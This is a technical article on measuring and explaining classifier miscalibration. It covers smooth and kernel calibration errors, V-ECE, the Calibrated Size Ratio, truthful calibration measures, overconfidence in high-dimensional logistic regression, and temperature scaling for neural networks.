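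Smooth calibration error doesn't use bins. It is the largest possible average of $w(v)(y - v)$ over the cases, where $v$ is the score, $y$ is 1 or 0, and $w(v)$ is a weight between −1 and 1. The weight may not change faster than the score, so cases with nearly equal scores must have nearly equal weights. For the altered predictor, the error is about 0.0005. In the three-level example, with $y = 1$ for a right answer, it is 0.072, a little below ECE, because the weights can't fully separate the underconfident group from the overconfident ones. Błasiok and colleagues prove that this measure stays within a factor of two of the smallest distance compatible with the scores and labels.

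Kernel calibration error instead multiplies the errors $y - v$ of every pair of cases and gives more weight to pairs with closer scores. The measure tracks the true distance from calibration when the weight decays exponentially with the gap between scores (the Laplace kernel), but not when it follows the more familiar bell-shaped Gaussian kernel. In the example, the Laplace version gives 0.070.

SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran developed from this theory, also produces a smooth reliability diagram. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), it uses a Gaussian kernel to average the errors of cases with nearby scores, and reflects the kernel at 0 and 1 to avoid distortion there. The user doesn't have to choose the kernel's width, because the method searches for the width that equals the resulting error.

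### Proper scoring rules and the two parts of a loss

The measures so far try to isolate calibration, while the log loss and the Brier score measure the quality of the probabilities as a whole. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that someone who believes an event has probability $q$ minimises the expected loss by reporting $q$. They are also strictly proper, meaning that any other report has a higher expected loss. The absolute difference between report and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, even though it looks like a sensible loss. For an event with a 70 percent probability, reporting 70 percent has an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting 100 percent has only 0.30.

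Calibration error is one part of a proper score. Take a group of answers with confidence $s$ and accuracy $c$, and apply the Brier score to the event that the answer is right. A right answer costs $(1-s)^2$ and a wrong one costs $s^2$, so the average is

$$c(1-s)^2 + (1-c)s^2 = s^2 - 2cs + c = \underbrace{(s-c)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{c(1-c)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

Averaging over the three groups in the example gives a calibration error of

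$$0.2 \times 0.05^2 + 0.3 \times 0.10^2 + 0.5 \times 0.10^2 = 0.0085$$

and a refinement error of

$$0.2 \times 0.2275 + 0.3 \times 0.21 + 0.5 \times 0.1275 = 0.17225.$$

Their sum, 0.18075, is the Brier score, most of which is unrelated to calibration here. The refinement error is the sum of the grouping loss and the irreducible loss from the three-part formula for patients' risks.

The log loss splits in the same way:

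$$-c\log s-(1-c)\log(1-s) = \underbrace{c\log\frac{c}{s} + (1-c)\log\frac{1-c}{1-s}}_{\text{calibration}} \; \underbrace{-\,c\log c-(1-c)\log(1-c)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration part of the log loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and the refinement part is the entropy of the outcome, its remaining unpredictability. In the example, the log loss of 0.569 is the sum of 0.045 for calibration and 0.524 for refinement. Because the log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence near certainty, the group at 0.95 accounts for 79 percent of the calibration error, compared with 59 percent under the Brier score and 56 percent of ECE.

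### The loss that relabelling can remove

The formulas above require the true frequency $c$ at each score, which nobody knows. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, found a way to express the calibration error without it. They prove that, for any proper loss,

$$\text{calibration error}(f) = \text{loss}(f) - \min_{g}\, \text{loss}(g \circ f),$$

where $g$ may be any function that replaces one set of reported probabilities with another. The reason is that, under a proper loss, the best replacement for an output is the actual frequency of each label among the cases that share it, which is exactly what perfect recalibration reports. In the example, the best relabelling changes 0.60 to 0.65, 0.80 to 0.70 and 0.95 to 0.85, and the Brier score falls by 0.0085.

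This turns measurement into an ordinary fitting problem. A tester fits a recalibration function and measures how much the loss falls, which requires no bins, even with many classes. With a finite sample, the tester can't search over all functions, because some would memorise the labels. Berta and colleagues therefore use temperature scaling for neural networks. This let them track the two errors through training, and they found that the errors reach their minimums at different times.

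Temperature scaling doesn't always find the best relabelling. If "right" and "wrong" are the two classes in the three-level example, the best temperature is about 1.7, which changes the scores to roughly 0.56, 0.70 and 0.86. The first score should have risen, but a temperature above 1 lowers every confidence score. Even so, the log loss falls by 0.041, compared with 0.045 for a perfect relabelling.

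No single proper loss corresponds to ECE, because its gaps are absolute rather than squared or logarithmic. *V-ECE* instead uses a different proper loss for each reported score. With two classes, the method fits a recalibration function on part of the data. On the rest, it takes the score minus the outcome where the function would lower the score, and the outcome minus the score where the function would raise it. The estimate is the average of these differences. Only the direction of each correction matters, so a crude function can do well. In the example, temperature scaling gets one of the three directions wrong, and the estimate is $-0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.07$ instead of 0.09. Since a wrong direction can only reduce the average, the method underestimates the error in expectation, whereas the binned ECE tends to overestimate it.

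To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers with a known calibration error. They took 176 two-class classifiers (eight models on each of 22 datasets), fitted a model of how often each score was followed by a "yes", and drew new labels at the frequencies that model gave. The true ECE had a median of 0.012. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated it in 69 to 98 percent of trials, while the V-ECE variants did so in 13 to 34 percent. The default V-ECE recovered a median of 84 percent of the true error.

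On these two-class problems, which had test sets of about 900 to 10,000 examples, V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. With more classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimators, and the only one that predates it overestimated the error in 99 percent of the trials. The benchmark's labels come from a fitted model, so its patterns of miscalibration may differ from those of other classifiers. Still, binned ECE seems a reasonable choice with two classes and a large test set, but a poor one for evaluating the full list of class probabilities.

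### Why a low ECE is weak evidence

Suppose the classifier in the example reported 0.765, its overall accuracy, with every answer instead of its three levels. Like the radio predictor that gave every channel 25 percent, it would be calibrated but uninformative, with an ECE of zero for any choice of bins. Its Brier score would be 0.1798, slightly better than the original 0.1808. The information in the original scores lowers the Brier score by 0.0075, but their miscalibration raises it by 0.0085. After recalibration, the three levels score 0.1723, which is better than the constant report.

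The 0.0075 is the classifier's sharpness, the amount by which its calibrated scores improve on a constant prediction. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting sharpness with calibration. The paper's comparison of two recalibration methods, histogram binning and isotonic regression, was much harder to make from SmoothECE diagrams, which omit sharpness. Reporting the Brier score or log loss next to ECE serves a similar purpose. Neither loss can replace ECE, though, because a perfectly calibrated forecast for a fair coin still has a Brier score of 0.25.

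A low ECE can also hide a few very confident mistakes. ECE treats a gap of 5 percentage points the same at every level of confidence. At 55 percent confidence, such a gap means an error rate of 50 percent instead of 45. At 95 percent it means 10 percent instead of 5, twice as many errors as the score implies. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, published in May, therefore propose the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), which divides each error by the probability of error that the classifier reported:

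$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{answer } i \text{ is wrong}} \frac{1}{1 - \text{confidence}_i}$$

If the classifier is calibrated, a share $1-c$ of the answers at confidence $c$ is wrong and each counts $1/(1-c)$, so the expected ratio is 1. The three-level example has a ratio of 2.1, which means a calibrated classifier would be expected to need 2.1 times as many answers to accumulate these errors. The standard deviation under calibration is about 0.1, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In a test of 1,000 answers, one wrong answer at a confidence of 99.999 percent adds 100 to the ratio but changes ECE by at most about 0.001.

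Martin-Maroto and colleagues applied the ratio to 15 datasets with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. Without recalibration, the ratio was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets. After isotonic regression, it was that high on ten, and on several it exceeded 100,000. Isotonic regression assigns a confidence of exactly 1 to the highest scores if every validation example in that range was classified correctly, so a single later mistake there can make the ratio extremely large. After Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, no dataset had a ratio more than three standard deviations above 1.

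Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in the ratio, as they can in average confidence minus accuracy. If half of the answers have a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other half have 0.90 and 0.85, the ratio is exactly 1 although ECE is 0.125. The ratio is also very noisy when many scores are close to 1. In one set of simulations with perfect calibration and mostly high scores, its standard deviation averaged 12.6. The ratio is useful for detecting severe overconfidence, but a value near 1 doesn't establish calibration.

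### How a forecaster could game the measure

A forecaster who knows how calibration is measured can score better by misreporting. Suppose that over 300 days, rain is a coin flip on each of the first 100, impossible on the next 100, and certain on the last 100. An honest forecaster who knows this reports 50, 0 and 100 percent. If it rains on 54 of the first 100 days, the honest forecasts have a gap of 0.04 on a third of the days, so ECE is about 0.013. A dishonest forecaster can reduce ECE to zero by also reporting 50 percent on eight of the days when rain is impossible, because it then rains on 54 of the 108 days with a 50 percent forecast. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme to explain the problem, which *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) was the first to study systematically.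 The 2024 paper examined the existing measures for sequential forecasts and found all of them far from truthful, meaning that honest forecasts don't come close to minimising the expected error.

Forecasters can have an incentive to misreport even when they make all their forecasts at once. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider people whose true probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster gives each person a different forecast, so the observed frequency at each forecast is 0 or 1, and the exact ECE is at least one third. Someone who reports 50 percent for everyone has an ECE near zero. Binning and smoothing reduce the difference but don't remove the incentive. Under all the calibration measures known before that paper, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increased the measured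 error, whatever the outcomes.

Measures based on decisions have a similar flaw. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that under one of them, U-calibration, forecasters can gain by hedging, for instance by reporting 75 percent for an event they know will happen.

If developers try many neural networks or settings and keep the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), they may favour outputs that bunch together over outputs that distinguish cases.

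Hartline and colleagues found a measure that removes the incentive when all forecasts come at once. Their averaged two-bin error divides the scores at a random boundary, adds up forecast minus outcome on each side, squares the two sums, divides by the square of the number of cases $T$, and averages over all positions of the boundary. In the three-level example it is 0.0049. In ordinary binned ECE with squared gaps, each bin's squared sum is also divided by the size of the bin. Noise then contributes more when the forecasts spread over more bins, so bunching them pays. Without that division, the noise adds up to

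$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the true probability in case $t$. This is the same whatever the forecaster reports, and only the systematic error is left to minimise. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends truthful measures to more than two classes and reports that they give consistent results across different numbers of bins.

A calibration measure can be truthful without testing whether forecasts are useful. Honest individual forecasts have a lower two-bin error than a constant forecast at the base rate, but the gap shrinks as the sample grows because both errors approach zero.

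Gokul and colleagues proved in August 2026 that no measure of miscalibration for sequential forecasts can be exactly truthful if it is also complete and sound. A measure is complete if a calibrated forecaster's error vanishes as the record grows, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. Suppose 50 coin flips are followed by 50 certain successes, and by extreme bad luck every flip fails. An honest forecaster's record then includes 50 forecasts of 50 percent with no successes. A forecaster who keeps reporting 50 percent through the certain successes has 50 successes in 100 forecasts and so appears perfectly calibrated. In a long enough series, a sound and complete measure that ignores the order of events must assign a lower error to the dishonest record. The full proof also covers measures that depend on order.

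Such histories are so rare that the incentive can be made tiny. Gokul and colleagues subtract a small allowance for sampling noise from the smooth calibration error and add a small multiple of the squared error. Under the resulting measure, an honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable expected error by a fraction that shrinks almost exponentially with the length of the record.

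### Which measure answers which question

The right measure depends on what the tester wants to know. The values below are for the three-level example.

| Question | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How far is confidence from accuracy on average? | ECE | 0.09 |
| At which scores, and in which direction? | Reliability diagram, with ECE split by direction | 0.08 over, 0.01 under |
| How bad is the worst range of scores? | Maximum calibration error | 0.10 |
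| How close is the classifier to a calibrated one, ignoring tiny changes in its scores? | Smooth or Laplace-kernel calibration error | 0.072 or 0.070 |
| How much loss would perfect recalibration remove? | Calibration part of the Brier score or log loss | 0.0085 or 0.045 |
| How good are the probabilities overall? | Brier score or log loss | 0.181 or 0.569 |
| Are confident mistakes more common than the scores imply? | Calibrated Size Ratio | 2.1 |
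| Is a forecaster calibrated who would gain from looking calibrated? | Averaged two-bin error | 0.0049 |

The Brier score or log loss after recalibration seems the best guide for choosing between classifiers, since recalibrating is easy and can't add information that the scores lack. Someone who has to use a classifier's scores as they are should look at the loss before recalibration and at a reliability diagram that shows the number of predictions in each bin. If the classifier outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one, the relevant measures are coverage and inefficiency.

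## Why one fitted set of parameters is overconfident even when the model is right

A classifier minimises its expected log loss by reporting true probabilities, so training on the log loss should produce calibrated scores. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out the apparent paradox that temperature scaling usually minimises the same loss as training, yet still improves calibration. The usual explanation is overfitting. A classifier tends to be overconfident even when it has exactly the right form and several examples per parameter, although people tend to associate overfitting with models that are too large. Logistic regression is simple enough to show why.

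### Training loss and population loss

True probabilities minimise the average loss over the whole population, but the fitted parameters minimise it over one sample, chance patterns included.

Suppose a clinic sorts its patients into many groups of ten and fits a model with one risk of illness per group. Every patient's true risk is 50 percent. The model can represent this, but its training loss is lowest when it predicts each group's observed frequency, so if seven patients in a group fell ill, it predicts 70 percent. These frequencies vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If the model's answer is always the more common outcome in the group, its confidence averages 62 percent. It looks perfectly calibrated on the training data, where 62 percent of its answers are right, but only 50 percent are right on new patients.

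Rescaling the logits on the training data would not help. If multiplying them all by some number lowered the training loss, the fit would not have been the minimum. Fitting a temperature on the training data would therefore give exactly 1. Temperature scaling can correct the overconfidence only because it is fitted on new data.

Medical statisticians call the best multiplier for the logits the calibration slope, and they usually fit an intercept with it. A slope below 1 means that the logits are too large in magnitude. When researchers have no held-out patients, they often estimate the slope with the bootstrap, which refits the model to samples drawn with replacement from the training data. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (Park and Lee, 2026) proves that if the number of predictors is a fixed fraction of the number of patients, the standard bootstrap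 correction can stay biased however many bootstrap samples it uses. One reason is that each bootstrap sample contains only about 63 percent of the patients, so the refits have more predictors per distinct patient than the original fit. When the predictors carry no information about the outcome and are few compared with the patients, the bootstrap estimate of the slope is about one half, although the true slope is zero.

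### Inflated coefficients

In two-class logistic regression, the logit is a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top x$. Suppose the labels follow this model, with true weights $w_*$. According to textbooks, the fitted weights are then nearly unbiased in large samples, and a common rule of thumb is to have five or ten examples per feature.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, showed that maximum likelihood can inflate the coefficients even when the logistic model is correct. They simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features. The true logits had a variance of 5, so about 95 percent of the true probabilities lay between 1 and 99 percent. The fitted coefficients were centred on 1.499 times their true values. With ten examples per feature instead of five, the factor was 1.168. A larger sample does not reduce this inflation if the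 number of features grows in proportion. At ten examples per feature, the measured factor was 1.170 with 2,000 examples and 1.168 with 8,000.

The cause is the same as in the clinic. With 800 weights to adjust, the model can fit chance patterns in the sample, which makes the two classes look easier to tell apart than they are. When classes are easy to tell apart, larger logits reduce the log loss.

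Inflating the logits by a factor of 1.499 turns a true logit of 1 into about 1.5, which raises the predicted probability from 73 to 82 percent. A true logit of 2 becomes about 3, which raises the probability from 88 to 95 percent.

This calculation leaves out the scatter around the slope. Each fitted coefficient also has a random error, and over 800 features these errors add noise to the fitted logit with a standard deviation of about 2.1, nearly as large as the true logits' standard deviation of 2.2. Among cases with a true probability of 73 percent, about two thirds get a reported probability between 35 and 97 percent, and the rest fall outside that range. The noise doesn't cancel when cases are grouped by score, because many of the highest scores belong to cases whose logits the noise pushed up. Cases reported at 95 percent therefore have the outcome less often than the 88 percent of the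 time that inflation alone would suggest.

### Overconfidence at every level

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that this happens at every level of confidence. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The features are independent and normally distributed.
- The labels follow a logistic model, and the fit uses the same model without any penalty on the weights.
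- The number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together, and their ratio $d/n$ approaches a small positive constant.
- The length of the true weight vector, $\|w_*\|$, stays fixed.

Then, for every reported probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1, the actual frequency is lower than $p$, and for small ratios

$$p - \Pr(y = 1 \mid \text{reported } p) \approx C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0.$$

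Probabilities below 0.5 are too low by the same argument. The average gap over all scores, which is the exact version of ECE, is also of order $d/n$.

The proof has three steps. The first is geometric. Let $\hat w$ be the fitted weights and $\theta$ the angle between them and the true ones. Inputs that share a score have the same fitted logit, but their true logits still vary, because the true logit depends partly on a direction that the fitted weights miss. With normal features, the actual frequency at score $p$ is

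$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_*\|\cos\theta}{\|\hat w\|}\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_*\|\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the reported logit and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. In the second step, Bai and colleagues use Sur and Candès's theory to show that $\|\hat w\|$ and $\theta$ settle at fixed values as the data grow, so the error no longer depends on the luck of the sample. The third step works out these values for small $d/n$ and gives

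$$C_p = a\,z\,\sigma'(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,\sigma''(z), \qquad z = \sigma^{-1}(p),$$

with positive constants $a$ and $b$ that do not depend on $p$. The first term is positive because the reported logits are too large. The second comes from the variation in the true logits. Above 50 percent the logistic curve bends downwards, so a logit that is lower than average reduces the probability by more than an equally higher one raises it. This makes the second term positive too.

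The frequency formula holds for any fitted weights when the features are normal, so it can be applied to Sur and Candès's two settings:

| Features per example | Inflation of coefficients | Right when reporting 82% | Right when reporting 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 73% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 64% | 75% |

With 0.2 features per example, answers reported with 95 percent confidence are wrong five times as often as they should be. Doubling the ratio of features to examples doubles the calibration error at 82 percent confidence, from 9 points to 18, but more than doubles it at 95 percent. The error is therefore only approximately proportional to the ratio when the ratio is this high.

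Shrinking the fitted weight vector to the length of the true one would still leave the classifier overconfident, because the fitted vector points in a slightly wrong direction. In the second row, the fitted vector is about 1.8 times as long as the true one, but the logits need dividing by about 2.6, which makes the corrected vector about a third shorter than the true one. Berta and colleagues give an exact condition for a related model in which each class is normally distributed. That classifier is calibrated when $\|\hat w\| = \|w_*\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, and lengths and angles are measured relative to the spread of the features. They call the left side the model's confidence and the right side its expertise.

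Bai and colleagues tested the theorem in simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The fit was overconfident at every ratio of features to examples, and the average curves almost matched the theory. They also trained multi-class logistic regression on 25,000 images from five classes of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features. The model was overconfident, but this could have been because a linear model is surely wrong for photographs. They therefore drew new labels from the fitted model's own probabilities and trained again, so that the model was right by construction. The overconfidence was worse than with the real labels.

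### When the classes can be separated perfectly

With enough features, some set of weights puts every training example on the correct side of 50 percent. Such data are called linearly separable. Doubling those weights raises the predicted probability of every training label, which lowers the unpenalised loss. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite weights minimise the loss.

Data can be separable even if the labels are pure noise. Sur and Candès explain that, in large samples with random labels, a finite fit exists if there are fewer than half as many features as examples, but not above that ratio. The threshold falls as the real signal gets stronger. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes that, in a finite sample, whether a finite fit exists is random because it depends on the data drawn.

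*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent, which lowers the training loss in small steps. The weights grow without limit, while their direction converges to that of the boundary that separates the training classes with the widest margin. Confidence therefore approaches 100 percent for every input that is not exactly on the boundary. If the labels are noisy, the population log loss goes to infinity, and the predicted probabilities stay a fixed distance from the true ones. Accuracy need not suffer much, because it depends only on the direction of the weights.

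Moderate confidence scores also become uninformative. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) examined answers given with 75 percent confidence. In their setting, the data were separable when there were fewer than about 2.4 examples per feature, and these answers were then right only half the time. Once the weights are huge, a score of 75 percent occurs only very close to the decision boundary, where the classifier is practically guessing.

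This case occurs in practice. Neural network researchers often train linear classifiers, called probes, on a network's internal activations. According to *RAPTOR* (2026), such probes often have about as many features as labelled examples, or more. Many deep networks can also fit all their training labels.

Stopping gradient descent early avoids this overconfidence. Wu and colleagues prove that, for every correctly specified problem of the kind they study, some stopping time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the sample grows, even with more features than examples. Their stopping rule depends on the unknown true weights, so a practitioner would have to choose the time using held-out data. Still, the number of parameters isn't enough to explain the overconfidence, because the same model trained on the same data can be well or badly calibrated depending on how long it trains.

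### Comparison with the best possible classifier

Part of the error in a fitted probability comes from the fitting method and part from the limits of the data. To separate the two, Clarté and colleagues compared three probabilities for the same input: the true probability, the one from logistic regression, and the Bayes-optimal one. The Bayes-optimal probability averages over the posterior with the correct prior and likelihood, which makes it the best prediction possible from the training data. In their model, where features and weights are normally distributed, a fast algorithm computes this average exactly in the limit of many features.

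The Bayes-optimal probabilities were calibrated at every level. Each one is the chance of the label given the input and the training data, so the label occurs at that rate among cases with the same score. Unpenalised logistic regression was almost as accurate but overconfident, so nearly all of its avoidable error was in its confidence scores. With ten examples per feature and moderate noise, its error rate was 17.4 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the Bayes-optimal classifier and 14.8 percent for a classifier using the true weights.

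Recalibration can match each fitted score to the average true probability at that score, but the true probabilities vary widely around that average. Clarté and colleagues therefore call calibration "only a very partial fix". In Sur and Candès's example with five examples per feature, recalibration should lower answers reported at 95 percent to 75 percent, but only about two thirds of the true probabilities behind those answers lie between about 55 and 93 percent. This is the grouping loss described earlier, and it occurs here even though the model has exactly the right form.

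Among inputs with the same fitted score, the Bayes-optimal probabilities have the same average as the true ones, but Clarté and colleagues found that they vary much less around it. A recalibrated fit is therefore fairly close to the best prediction the data allow. Most of its remaining error on individual inputs comes from having too few examples to learn the true weights, and no method could remove that error without more information.

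### Regularisation can reverse the error

Few people fit a logistic regression without regularisation, which is usually the penalty on squared weights mentioned earlier, written here as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019) points out that regularisation makes it possible to estimate the weights even when no unpenalised fit exists.

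Clarté and colleagues found that logistic regression went from overconfident to underconfident as the penalty strength $\lambda$ increased. When $\lambda$ is very large, the weights shrink towards zero and every predicted probability approaches 50 percent, even if the direction of the weights still gives accurate answers. A single fitted set of parameters can therefore be either overconfident or underconfident.

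In practice people choose $\lambda$ on validation data, and the criterion they use affects calibration. Clarté and colleagues compared the penalty with the lowest validation log loss to the one with the fewest validation errors. The two gave almost the same test loss and error rate. In most settings, choosing by log loss gave a much less overconfident classifier, which was slightly underconfident when there were few examples. With more data and more noise, choosing by log loss gave the more overconfident classifier. Better calibration also did not guarantee better individual probabilities. In the cases they plotted, the Bayes-optimal probabilities varied more among examples with the same score when the penalty was chosen by log loss.

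A single penalty strength has to control both the direction and the length of the weights. Berta and colleagues show that the refinement error depends only on the direction, while the calibration error also depends on the length, and that different penalties usually minimise the two errors. In one case with half as many features as examples, choosing the penalty for refinement and then rescaling the logits lowered the predicted log loss by 2 percent. In other settings the reduction reached 25 percent.

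Rescaling has some theoretical support. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, derive the best possible correction of the logits from the angle between the fitted and true weights. They prove that Platt scaling converges to this correction as the held-out set grows, if the true curve is a normal distribution function, which closely resembles the logistic one. They also tested penalised fits on features from three pretrained networks, with simulated labels so that the true weights were known:

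| Features | ECE before correction | ECE using the true angle | ECE after Platt scaling on 500 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| News posts | 0.139 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Molecules | 0.139 | 0.013 | 0.018 |

These features are not normally distributed, so the large errors in the first column suggest that the problem also occurs when the theory's assumptions don't hold. The third column is a more realistic guide to what a user could achieve. Li and Sur used the true angle because their estimate of it was unstable on real features.

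### Ample data and other link functions

The theorem of Bai and colleagues matters less when there are few features. If the number of features $d$ stays fixed while the number of examples $n$ grows, the calibration error at a given score is mostly random, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and is about as likely to be negative as positive. The systematic part, of order $d/n$, exceeds the random part when $d$ is more than roughly $\sqrt{n}$, leaving constants aside. With 4,000 examples, that is about 63 features. In a logistic regression with five features and 4,000 patients, this source of overconfidence is small, and the fitted model may well be slightly underconfident.

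The result also depends on the link function, the curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability. Bai and colleagues extend the theorem to other smooth, symmetric curves, again assuming that the model is right and that the loss matches the curve. Wherever the curve bends downwards above 50 percent, the fit is overconfident when $d/n$ is small enough. If it bends upwards strongly enough, the second term of $C_p$ can outweigh the first and make the fit underconfident. They constructed such a curve,

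$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } |z| \le 2\pi,$$

with values of 0 and 1 outside this range. In simulations the fit was underconfident, but only for reported probabilities between about 50 and 51 percent. No curve of this kind can produce underconfidence at every level, because it has to flatten out as it approaches 100 percent.

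## Why trained neural networks misstate their confidence

The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier whose inputs are features that the earlier layers compute. Because those layers learn too, a large network can often separate all of its training examples. Larger weights then keep lowering the training loss, much as they do in logistic regression on separable data. This explains why many networks are overconfident, but not why several recent image models are underconfident or why the size and direction of the calibration error can change when the inputs change.

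### How logits outgrow accuracy

With two classes, the margin $m$ of an example is the logit of its true class minus the logit of the other class. The classifier is right when the margin is positive, and the log loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly with a margin of 3, which gives a confidence of 95 percent. On new examples its confidence is still 95 percent, but it is right only 90 percent of the time, so the margin is 3 on 90 percent of them and −3 on the rest.

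The network has no training mistakes left to correct, but enlarging all its logits still lowers the training loss:

| Size of every margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.60 |

Doubling the logits, which raises the margin from 3 to 6, cuts the training loss from 0.049 to 0.0025 but raises the test loss from 0.35 to 0.60. The loss falls by less than 0.05 on each right answer but rises by about 3 on each wrong one. The test loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, where the network's confidence is 90 percent. Training can't find this margin because it depends on how often the network makes mistakes, and the network no longer makes any on the training set.

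### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues gave this explanation in 2017, after finding that the popular networks of the time were poorly calibrated. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error was 16.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for LeNet.

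Guo and colleagues then changed one feature of a network at a time. ECE grew substantially when they added layers to a ResNet, and also when they kept 14 layers and made each one wider. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Strengthening weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy. These results fit the mechanism, since larger networks fit their training data more easily and weight decay discourages large logits. However, they did not claim to have shown what causes the overconfidence.

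Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the predicted class. The user picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second because there is only one number to fit. In the two-class example, the best temperature is about 1.4 when the margins are 3 and about 2.7 when they are 6, and in both cases the network's confidence is then 90 percent.

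| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| News articles, 20 topics | Averaging network | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| News articles, 8 topics | Averaging network | 0.9% | 0.9% |

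More flexible corrections did no better than temperature scaling on images. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier, but the fitted multipliers came out nearly equal. Matrix scaling recomputes each logit as a weighted sum of all of them, which takes 10,100 parameters with 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 held-out images, it overfitted and raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5 percent. The success of a single temperature suggests that most of the error in average confidence came from logits that were all too large by a similar factor, as the mechanism predicts. But because temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every class, it can't correct a network that is too confident about one class and not confident enough about another, like the one Gupta and Ramdas examined.

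### Why stopping early is a compromise

Many developers limit the growth of the logits by early stopping. They measure the log loss on validation data after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep the version of the network with the lowest loss. This can discard a more accurate version. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while the log loss rose.

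Suppose further training raises the two-class network's accuracy from 90 to 92 percent and its margins from 3 to 6. The test loss rises from 0.35 to 0.48, so early stopping keeps the first version. After temperature scaling, though, the loss is 0.33 for the first version and 0.28 for the second. The second version was better at telling the classes apart, but its inflated logits made its loss higher before scaling.

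Berta and colleagues observed the same conflict in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its calibration error and refinement error were lowest at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither. They therefore propose choosing the epoch whose network has the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and then applying temperature scaling to that network.

To test this, they trained two networks ten times on each of three image datasets, for 300 epochs each time. The table gives the average test log loss. Both columns include temperature scaling at the end, so they differ only in the choice of epoch.

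| Network and data | Epoch with lowest loss | Epoch with lowest loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, house numbers | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The improvement is about 3 percent on CIFAR-100 and negligible on images of house numbers. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly changed, so the gain came from better probabilities. Berta and colleagues also tried the method on 196 tabular datasets, with both neural networks and decision trees. The benefit became clear at roughly 10,000 examples, but results on smaller datasets were noisy, probably because even a single temperature can overfit a small validation set.

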